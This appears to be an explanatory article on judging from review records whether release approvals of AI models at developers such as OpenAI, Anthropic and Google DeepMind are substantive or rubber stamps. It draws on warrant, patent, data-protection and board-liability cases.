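# How to Tell a Substantive Release Approval from a Rubber Stamp Using Review Records

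## What a release approval is and what its record contains

At large AI developers, a release approval is a recorded decision that people outside the company may use a trained model. The person or committee that makes the decision has the authority to refuse. Before deciding, the approver and usually some advisers review test results, a risk assessment and a description of the safeguards.

A release review is substantive if its outcome depends on whether the material has a fault serious enough to stop the release, and a rubber stamp if the outcome would be the same either way. The signature looks the same in both cases, so any evidence of the difference has to come from the review record, which is everything the process leaves behind: access logs, comments, successive versions, minutes, and the dated decision.

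Few developers publish these records. Most empirical research on approvals comes from other settings where one person signs off on another's work, such as search warrants, company boards, drug approval, patents, research ethics and software code review.

### Who prepares, who reviews and who may refuse

The people who built or tested the model normally prepare the submission, which contains the test results, risk assessment, safeguards and proposed decision. Reviewers read it, ask questions and often make a recommendation, and then the approver decides. Sometimes the reviewer is also the approver. When they are different people, it matters which of them can actually block the release.

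OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* separates the roles. Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests for dangerous capabilities, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If a model needs safeguards against severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms.

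When OpenAI's advisory group judges the safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend different deployment conditions or stronger protection. It cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release and can decide without the group's involvement. The board may reverse that decision afterwards. The release approval is therefore the chief executive's decision, and an auditor who saw only the advisory group's file would not see it.

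These arrangements may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. Who does the preparatory work is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

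Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, decide together. Subject-matter experts first draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models and the measures against them. Other staff comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The two decision-makers receive the report and the comments, and determine whether the risk assessment is adequate and what should happen to any deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add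 little to the risk that other developers' models already create.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, but a significantly more capable model gets its own risk analysis when it becomes public. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. An outside reader studying the approval of a single release would first have to establish which document the approver had. Otherwise the reader could easily compare the length of one document with the time somebody spent on another.

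At Google, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases, and applications built on the models go through separate launch reviews, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the criteria for severe risks. The company assesses a new frontier model against a list of dangerous capability levels before the first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for a later version if the model has become capable enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable. A model that reaches a level for misuse may be released only if Google DeepMind judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough and that the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are secure enough.

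For the most serious levels, the submission includes a safety case, which Google DeepMind (2025) described in February as an assessable argument that the risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) confirmed that this argument is reviewed before an external launch. According to the framework, the judgements involved are often partly subjective. That is probably true at all three companies, and it is one reason that whether a given approval was substantive cannot be determined from the written rules alone.

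### The possible outcomes

A release review can end in five ways:

- clean approval, where the model may go out and the approver attaches no conditions;
- approval with conditions, where the model may go out but the approver requires something, either before launch (repair a filter, for instance) or after it (report on misuse within a month);
- deferral, where the approver puts off the decision until there is more evidence or more work on the safeguards;
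- withdrawal, where the team takes the submission back before anyone has decided;
- rejection, where the approver refuses.

Companies do not necessarily use these words. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, has no option called rejection. Its closest option is to find the safeguards insufficient and recommend what would be enough. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. A file of the group's recommendations could therefore contain no rejections but several decisions that delayed a launch. Anyone counting outcomes has to check how each decision affected the release.

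The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case because it seems to combine several outcomes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It then judged them sufficient for release, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model launched for a limited set of organisations two days after *Path to Astra* appeared, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days.

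In a release log, this could appear as a deferral followed by an approval with conditions, or just as easily as a single approval if nobody opened an entry until the extra work was complete. OpenAI's statement includes the kind of evidence one would expect in a submission. For instance, in the company's tests with prompts designed to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the statement doesn't include the approval date or any questions from reviewers.

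### The events in a review record

These reviews tend to take place in shared documents, a ticketing system or both, and this software usually records the time of each action. Six events are enough to calculate the main indicators.

| Event | What the record can hold | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Time, author, version and length of the submission | The full count of reviews, including any that end in withdrawal; the number of words to read |
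| First opened | Time at which each reviewer first opened the submission | The start of the reading time, and so the implied reading speed (words in the submission divided by the minutes the reviewer had it open) |
| Commented | Each question or remark, its author and the passage it concerns | The number and specificity of questions |
| Revised | Each new version and its differences from the last | Changes made in response to the review |
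| Decided | Outcome, approver, time, and any conditions with their due dates | The share of reviews that end in conditions or rejections; the end of the reading time |
| Launched | Planned and actual time of release | Slack (the time between the approval and the planned launch) |

The launch entry needs more care than most because a model may be released in stages. Astra went to a few organisations before it went to everybody else, and Google DeepMind's framework allows some low-risk deployments to a small number of trusted testers without the full capability assessment. The record should therefore make clear which launch an approval covers. It should also keep the launch date as planned on the day of the approval, because plans change, and if the date is overwritten, reviewers can't tell how much time was originally left before launch.

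The log may omit other parts of a review. A reviewer may have followed the tests for weeks before the submission arrived, read the submission on paper, or asked the hardest questions in a meeting where nobody took minutes. The record will then understate the work. It can also overstate the work if a document stays open on a screen while the reviewer is away.

The published commitments on record-keeping mostly concern the documents and the decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports to its advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Under its procedure, Anthropic passes internal comments up with the report, which should preserve at least some of the objections. Anthropic also promises to share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. None of these commitments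 covers version histories or records of when documents were opened. The software may well keep those anyway, but a company that wants them for a later audit would have to decide in advance how long to retain them.

### Why outsiders will read these records

Much of this began as voluntary practice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes that company frameworks of this type served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Three American states now have laws on the subject, at different stages:

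- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
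- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires an independent audit of large frontier developers every year, the first state law to do so.

The details on California and New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and those on the Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). None of the duties listed requires a developer to measure reading time, count questions or leave a minimum gap between approval and launch. Their connection with review records is indirect. A developer that publishes a framework has publicly described how it handles severe risks, and after an incident or a complaint somebody is likely to ask whether it followed that description.

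OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, gives an idea of what an auditor could check. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. It also commits to recording why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. An auditor could find the written justification well argued, but would need the review comments, document versions and timestamps to learn whether anyone tested the argument before launch.

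Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers only procedural compliance and excludes "substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that the right people received the report and signed it, but a rubber-stamp approval could easily pass this check if every step took place in the right order.

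Outsiders are also gaining access to the evidence behind submissions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) had begun independent evaluations of the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment. Such work could show that a submission was wrong, but readers would still need the review record to judge whether the approver would have noticed.

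### An invented log

Real release logs are rarely public, so the calculations use an invented one. It records 24 release reviews at one developer, none of which stopped a release. Nineteen ended in approval without conditions, and five in approval with conditions that all fell due after launch.

Review 17 is one of those five. Its record contains the following:

- The submission has 90,000 words.
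- The approver opened it on Tuesday at 14:00.
- The comments contain six questions.
- One sentence of the submission changed.
- The approver approved the release at 15:30 the same day.
- The launch was on Thursday at 09:00, as planned.

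## What makes a review substantive

Whether Review 17 was substantive depends on what the approver would have done if the submission had contained a disqualifying flaw. A disqualifying flaw is one that, under the developer's own rules, should stop the release until somebody fixes it. An example is a filter that fails against a well-known attack that the rules require it to withstand.

For a single review, nobody can observe both possibilities. Over many reviews, the question comes down to two rates:

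- The catch rate is the share of submissions with a disqualifying flaw that the review stops.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of submissions without such a flaw that the review stops.

A review is substantive to the degree that its catch rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. In a rubber stamp, the two rates are equal. Both rates count a release as stopped if the review rejects it, defers it, causes its withdrawal, or holds it until the team has made a repair. A condition due after launch doesn't count, because the model is already out by then.

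### A worked example

Suppose that a developer reviews 100 submissions and that 20 of them have a disqualifying flaw. The figures are invented.

| | Flaw | No flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Approved | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The catch rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%, a difference of 65 percentage points. Medical statisticians call this difference Youden's index and use it to summarise how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones.

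The difference between the two approval rates also determines how much an outsider can learn from an approval. Before the review, 20% of submissions have a flaw, but only 5 of the 77 approved submissions do, or about 6%. If reviewers approved flawed and sound submissions at the same rate, 20% of approved submissions would still have a flaw, and approval would be no evidence of safety.

Here is how some other reviewers would do with the same 100 submissions:

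| Reviewer | Flawed submissions stopped (of 20) | Sound submissions stopped (of 80) | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate | Flawed share of approved submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 points | 20% |
| Refuses everything | 20 | 80 | 0 points | No approvals |
| Refuses a quarter at random | 5 | 20 | 0 points | 20% |
| Is attentive but lenient | 6 | 0 | 30 points | 15% |

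The random reviewer refuses 25 submissions, two more than the reviewer in the first table, but the approved models are no safer on average than the full set. Refusing everything keeps every flawed model off the market, but it is still a rubber stamp because the contents of the submission make no difference to the outcome. The difference between the rates can be negative, for instance if reviewers stop teams that describe their weaknesses candidly and approve teams that hide them.

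No review in the invented log stopped a release, so the false-alarm rate was zero. The catch rate is unknown unless somebody finds out which submissions, if any, had a flaw. Estimating it from the log means assuming how common flaws are. To measure it directly, a tester needs submissions with flaws they already know about.

### Reviews that resemble rubber stamps

The lenient reviewer in the table approves 94 of 100 submissions and refuses six, all of them flawed and perhaps the worst ones. Those refusals suggest the reviewer is paying attention, though someone who looked only at the outcomes could easily miss this. A lenient reviewer needs a stricter standard, but that might not help an inattentive reviewer, who could apply it just as carelessly.

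A diligent reviewer may also lack the expertise to recognise the flaw. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Self-described beginners repaired 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers repaired 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

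By the definition, a reviewer who can't recognise a certain kind of flaw is a rubber stamp for that kind of flaw, however hard they work, because the term describes the protection the review provides. For example, a security specialist might spot a weak filter but miss a statistical error in the test results. It therefore makes sense to ask which flaws a review can catch before asking whether it is substantive.

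Some reviewers can spot flaws but cannot block a release. Suppose an advisory panel objects to 75% of flawed submissions and 10% of sound ones, and the executive who decides accepts half of its objections regardless of merit. The release decision then has a catch rate of 37.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a difference of 32.5 percentage points, compared with 65 for the panel alone. If the executive always overrides the panel, the difference is zero. An auditor of OpenAI's releases would therefore have to assess the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive together.

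A senior person may sign within a minute because a capable committee has already spent weeks on the submission. The signature adds nothing, but the process as a whole may be substantive if the committee could have stopped the release. The danger is that the committee checks less carefully because it expects the signatory to check, while the signatory assumes the committee already has.

Two harder cases test the definition. In one, an expert follows a project for months and then approves the release in five minutes. The approval is substantive if the expert would have noticed a disqualifying flaw during those months and refused to sign. This is a realistic way to work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and monitored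 its work, as well as reviewing the result. But the earlier work covers only what the expert saw, so if the team replaced a safeguard in the final week, five minutes probably isn't enough to review the change.

In the other case, a committee deliberates for forty hours but cannot reject a release. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, so its approval is a rubber stamp. The members may still do some good as advisers, but only if the developers choose to fix the problems they point out. If the rules required those fixes before launch, the committee would have the power to stop a release.

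### How courts and regulators draw the line

Judges and regulators rarely know a reviewer's catch rate, so they have to decide from the facts of each case whether the reviewer exercised real judgement.

The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerned the board of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars. On 20 September 1980, the board agreed to sell the company for $55 a share. The judges held that the decision was not an informed one and that the directors had been grossly negligent. They relied on facts that included these:

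- Apart from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and the company's president, no director knew the purpose of the meeting in advance.
- The meeting lasted about two hours, and the directors relied mainly on Van Gorkom's 20-minute oral presentation.
- Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them, and no director read it before Van Gorkom signed it that evening.
- The directors had no documents to support the price and did not know what the company was worth.
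- No crisis or emergency required such a quick decision, although the buyer had set a deadline of the following evening.

A good review record would normally show much of this, including when people received notice, when the documents arrived and how long the meeting took. It might also include the senior managers' reaction. They heard about the sale an hour before the board did, and most of them opposed it. The chief financial officer thought the price was too low, but the managers had no vote.

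The directors were highly qualified and knew the company well, as they argued, and four of the five outside directors were chief executives. But they didn't know how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55, and he hadn't read the agreement he was describing. The expert who approves in five minutes could likewise know the project thoroughly but know nothing about the particular decision.

The Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors' September decision on the information reasonably available at the time. It considered separately whether two later board meetings, which the lower court had counted in the directors' favour, had repaired that decision. By the same reasoning, a thorough review after a model's launch would not make the original approval substantive.

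The case is of limited use here. The judges asked whether the directors were informed, which is a weaker requirement than being likely to refuse a bad offer. They also had more evidence than the meeting minutes, because the shareholders' lawyers had questioned eight of the ten directors. The threshold may have changed since then. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, this is the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care. The state then let companies waive such damages, and liability on the same facts would be unlikely today.

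Data protection law comes closer to testing whether the reviewer made a difference. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company can avoid the restriction by having an employee confirm the software's decision, so regulators need a way to recognise a confirmation that is only for show. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that European guidelines don't accept symbolic involvement and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Even a diligent reviewer falls short of this standard if they can't recognise a flaw in the decision.

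In its July 2025 guidance, the Dutch Data Protection Authority expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For a release approval, this would suggest that the approver should look beyond the submission, for example at incidents with earlier models.

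Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the UK replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules on 5 February 2026. The UK regulator, the ICO, then published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). An article for employers on the legal directory Chambers summarises the UK test as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The timing requirement is also useful for releases, because a reviewer who can only attach conditions that fall due after launch has no influence on the launch.

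In the Uber case, two courts disagreed about the same procedure. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that a specialised team investigated such signals under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, the law firm De Clercq reports.

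On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, by another law firm, BDK Advokati, the judges saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them respond, and Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. Nobody disputed that the fourth driver had an interview before losing the account, and the judges considered it plausible that a human had really been involved in that case.

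The appeal court concluded that the employees' reviews were not shown to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", words that the barristers' chambers Fountain Court also quotes. WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to close the account.

The district court had relied on a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure affected outcomes. The appeal court's approach is closer to comparing a catch rate with a false-alarm rate. An interview is still fairly weak evidence. The fourth driver, who was interviewed, also lost the account, so the interview shows only that someone could have changed their mind. The approach also puts the burden of proof on the company, so an auditor who adopts it will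 classify some careful but badly documented reviews as rubber stamps.

The court ruled on the ride-hailing company Ola the same day. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that, across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated several processes as automated decisions, including ride assignment and the calculation of "fraud probability scores". The Ola dispute was largely about what the software calculated, so it is less helpful for judging a reviewer.

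A more recent penalty is also of limited relevance here. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reported in August that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The authority found no human intervention at all, so it did not have to decide whether a human review was merely symbolic. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

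### From the record to a verdict

An auditor who has only the review record can't see the two rates and has to infer the quality of the review from traces such as questions, changes and time spent. The inference depends on three premises:

1. Substantive reviews leave traces.
2. The record captures those traces.
3. Rubber stamps don't leave them.

An auditor needs premises 1 and 2 to conclude from an empty record that a review was a rubber stamp, and needs premise 3 to conclude from a full record that a review was substantive. An auditor could reasonably trust one conclusion and not the other.

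The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues helps test the premises because the researchers knew which code was defective. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with the coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result.

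The main objection to premise 1 is that reading and thinking leave few traces. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they repaired a silent defect, and 43% when they missed it. A log of comments and edits would contain little of that work. Total time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairs, so these figures don't show that making reviewers spend longer would help them find more defects.

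Premise 2 fails for any work that the log omits, such as the early oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. A gap in the record can be hard to interpret. In the Trans Union case, the directors later claimed that they had reserved the right to accept a better offer, but the minutes didn't mention it. The minutes alone can't show whether the record was incomplete or the directors embellished their account afterwards.

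Premise 3 is probably the weakest. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the mandatory one, so nearly all of them would have left some trace of diligence. But many of the checks could not have revealed the defect:

- In 40 tasks, participants examined a risk that was relevant to the requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
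- In 26, they repaired the defect. Participants repaired two more by other routes.

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had repaired the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to repair it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

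Before the experiment, the researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI and concluded that no single behaviour consistently marked effective or ineffective oversight. A short instruction to an AI system could reflect either carelessness or a precise idea of the task, and a long exchange could consist of little more than repeated requests to fix something. The large difference in time in the experiment suggests that traces can still be useful, but the same trace can come from a good review or a bad one.

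The experiment's catch rates do not apply to AI releases. The tasks were short, some participants considered the stakes low, and the share of defects repaired ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Release reviewers may have more expertise and more to lose, but they also face much longer submissions. The difference between checking something and checking the part that is wrong still seems likely to apply. The log of Review 17 records only the number of questions, and an approver could ask six questions without reaching even the first stage on the list.

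## Time spent relative to the volume of material

In Review 17, the approver had 90 minutes to review a 90,000-word submission. Reading all of it would have required a speed of 1,000 words a minute. Hardly anyone reads technical material that fast, so the approver almost certainly didn't read the whole submission in that time.

To estimate how much they could have read, an auditor has to assume a reading speed:

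*largest share read = reading speed × minutes open ÷ words in the submission*

A result of 100% or more means the approver had enough time to read everything. At 238 words a minute, the approver could have read at most 21,420 words, or 24% of the submission. At 650 words a minute, they could have read at most 58,500 words, or 65%. Reading the whole submission would take more than six hours at the lower speed and about two hours and twenty minutes at the higher one.

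Both speeds come from *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of how judges review search warrants. The lower speed is the average for adults reading non-fiction in English, according to a meta-analysis of 190 studies. The higher speed is the fastest of the four the study tried, and it is closer to scanning than to reading. People can look for words they already have in mind at 600 words a minute or more, but at such speeds they tend to miss even the main ideas.

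The calculation gives an upper limit on reading time because the approver also wrote six questions in those 90 minutes, and a file can stay open unread. The indicator can therefore rule out a full reading when the time is too short, but it can't prove that one took place, especially if the approver knows about the indicator and leaves the file open on purpose.

The limit matters because it affects the chance of catching a flaw. If a disqualifying flaw is visible in only one passage, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and nothing else hints at it, an approver who reads 24% of the submission has a 24% chance of reaching it, however expert they are. Reviewers can improve their odds by reading the riskiest sections first, but they might still miss a problem in an appendix.

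### Three minutes for a search warrant

In the United States, police often need a judge's permission to search a home or a phone. An officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a fairly low standard of evidence. Utah's judges review affidavits in an online system that records, to the second, when they first open each one and when they decide. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times for 33,465 reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

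| Outcome | Reviews | Time within which the fastest tenth ended | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

Times are in minutes and seconds. Leaving aside applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, which is odd because a judge can deny a warrant over one missing element but should check every element before approving it. The researchers think judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges may also have spent some of the extra time giving the reason that the system requires for a denial.

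The median approved affidavit had 979 words, so a judge who spent the median time of about three minutes on it would have read about 350 words a minute, which is quick but possible for a lawyer. The more extreme cases are harder to defend. In one, an officer wrote nearly 2,700 words, most of them dense with facts, to justify entering a home at night without knocking. The judge approved the warrant after 46 seconds, which implies a reading speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Even at 650 words a minute, the judge could have read less than a fifth of the justification.

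If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to review. Yet the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo said this suggested that the judges were "only doing a perfunctory reading".

That conclusion may be too strong to draw from one correlation. When the researchers controlled for other features of the warrant and the judge, 600 more words went with about one more minute of review. A few files that judges left open for hours can also pull the correlation towards zero, even if most judges spend longer on longer documents. The researchers excluded only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours, and the mean approval time was still 6:47, more than double the median.

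Comparisons between types of crime give mixed evidence that judges spend more time on longer affidavits. Affidavits about motor vehicle offences had a median of 659 words and took 1 minute 58 seconds to review, while those about violent crime had a median of 1,190 words and took 3 minutes 17 seconds. But judges spent only three seconds longer on affidavits about miscellaneous crimes than on those about property crimes, even though the median for miscellaneous crimes was 1,403 words, about 250 more.

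Judges and lawyers who saw early results objected that much of an affidavit is routine and doesn't need a close reading. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in several ways:

- Without drunk-driving cases, in which the affidavits are often almost identical, the median approval time rose from 2:50 to 3:11.
- Subtracting 188 words of standard text from every affidavit left the correlation at 0.069, as it must when every length falls by the same amount.
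- Counting only the facts of the case, which a language model had picked out, gave a correlation of 0.066.
- Without affidavits that closely resembled another one, the median fell slightly, to between 2:38 and 2:39.
- Without resubmissions, it was 2:53.

Routine text and repeat reviews therefore don't explain the short times. Counting only the facts makes the judges' times look somewhat more reasonable. The median affidavit contained 465 words of facts, which can be read at an ordinary speed in 2 minutes 50 seconds, but many individual approvals were too quick even for that.

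The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with weak grounds for the search. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. One, approved in 39 seconds, allowed an officer to seize a rose gold iPhone but didn't identify its owner. The officer had apparently filled in the form incorrectly, and the judge's warrant repeated the mistake. A careful reader would probably have noticed it, but the researchers didn't compare error rates between quick and slow reviews, so it isn't clear how many such mistakes more time would prevent.

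De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long a proper review should take. They also couldn't obtain the text of denied applications, which the state doesn't keep for long, so nobody can check whether the judges denied the worst ones. They conclude that the process is not a pure rubber stamp, because judges denied some warrants and did so at different rates, but that it probably misses less obvious problems.

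Comparing judges with one another partly makes up for the missing standard. Most judges had a median time of two to four minutes, but the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest in the same district. A developer with several approvers could compare them in the same way, provided they review similar submissions.

The formula applies to AI releases as well as to warrants, but the typical review times for warrants do not apply to releases. An affidavit is short and follows a familiar form, and the average judge in the study reviewed about 280 of them. A release approver may see only a few submissions a year, each perhaps a hundred times as long. But the approver may have followed the model's development for months, while the judge usually knows nothing about the case before opening the file.

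### Reading that the log misses

This prior knowledge is the best reason not to assume that a high implied reading speed means a rubber stamp. If the approver in Review 17 had already read most of the submission as a draft, 90 minutes might have been plenty for the rest. An auditor can check by comparing the draft with the submission and looking for records that the approver opened the draft. The table shows how different pieces of additional evidence, all invented, would change the calculation.

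| Additional evidence | Words left to read | Minutes for reading | Implied reading speed | Largest share read at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 24% |
| The approver spent 20 minutes writing questions | 90,000 | 70 | 1,286 | 19% |
| A third of the text is a template the approver knows | 60,000 | 90 | 667 | 36% |
| The approver had read all but 20,000 words in a draft | 20,000 | 90 | 222 | 100% |

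In the last case, the short review is no longer suspicious. But the auditor should ask for evidence of the earlier reading, since people may misremember how long they spent. Utah's judges were shocked to hear that any warrant review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate their own review times.

Skimming is a weaker defence because it works well mainly for formulaic text, where a reviewer knows what should be there and where to find it. A template for release submissions could make it easy to check that the developer ran every required test. But finding out that one test used the wrong version of the model might require a close reading of a section that looks normal. It therefore makes sense to exclude template text when calculating the implied reading speed, but to include the results and arguments that the team wrote for this release.

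The approver may also have relied on other people. Three advisers who each read a different third of Review 17's submission would need just over two hours each at 238 words a minute. The log should then show that they opened different sections. If all three read the same introduction, their combined time would greatly overstate how much of the submission they covered. Even if they divided the reading properly, they might miss a contradiction between sections that different people read. Utah's judges rarely pass affidavits to their clerks, so the problem hardly arises there.

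The American health insurer Cigna used software to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company considered appropriate. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too short to read a patient's file, and former employees said that the doctors never opened the files.

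Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply that July, Cigna (2023) said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it paid most of the claims automatically, and that the refusals made up less than 1% of the company's claims. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not give a different figure for the doctors' time in that reply.

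Most of these points defend the software, which may well have identified many claims the company was entitled to refuse, but they don't show that the doctors contributed anything. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and an independent doctor who read the medical record later found the test necessary. Cigna's process erred towards refusal, unlike most of the approvals considered here, but its short review times are just as informative. An AI developer whose approver signs whatever an automated test recommends would have to show that the test itself catches disqualifying flaws.

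### What happens when reviewers have less time

The warrant times can't show whether a judge who had longer would have decided differently. Patent reviews provide better evidence, because the US Patent Office reduces the time its examiners have for each application when it promotes them to a higher pay grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications the office dealt with between 2002 and 2012.

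Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search for earlier inventions that might make it invalid. A promotion usually cuts the allotted time by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion, since promoted examiners could differ from others in many ways. They also controlled for years of experience and used the fact that some promotions don't affect examination time. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better applications.

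With less time, examiners searched less, granted more patents, and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. Between the lowest and highest examiner grades compared, the allotted time fell by roughly half, and the grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The inventors who received these patents were also less likely to obtain patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. This suggests that examiners should have rejected many of the extra patents.

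The errors tended towards approval because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to refuse it has to grant it. A release review might instead require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, in which case less time would, in theory, lead to more delays. But if everyone expects the launch to go ahead unless somebody objects, the approver is in much the same position as the patent examiner.

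In a later paper, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) studied patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how a patient takes them. After an examiner's promotion, the share of these patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to examine, showed no such effect. A 2010 reform gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the signs of quality in secondary patents improved. This is valuable support for the effect of examination time because the reform had nothing to do with promotions.

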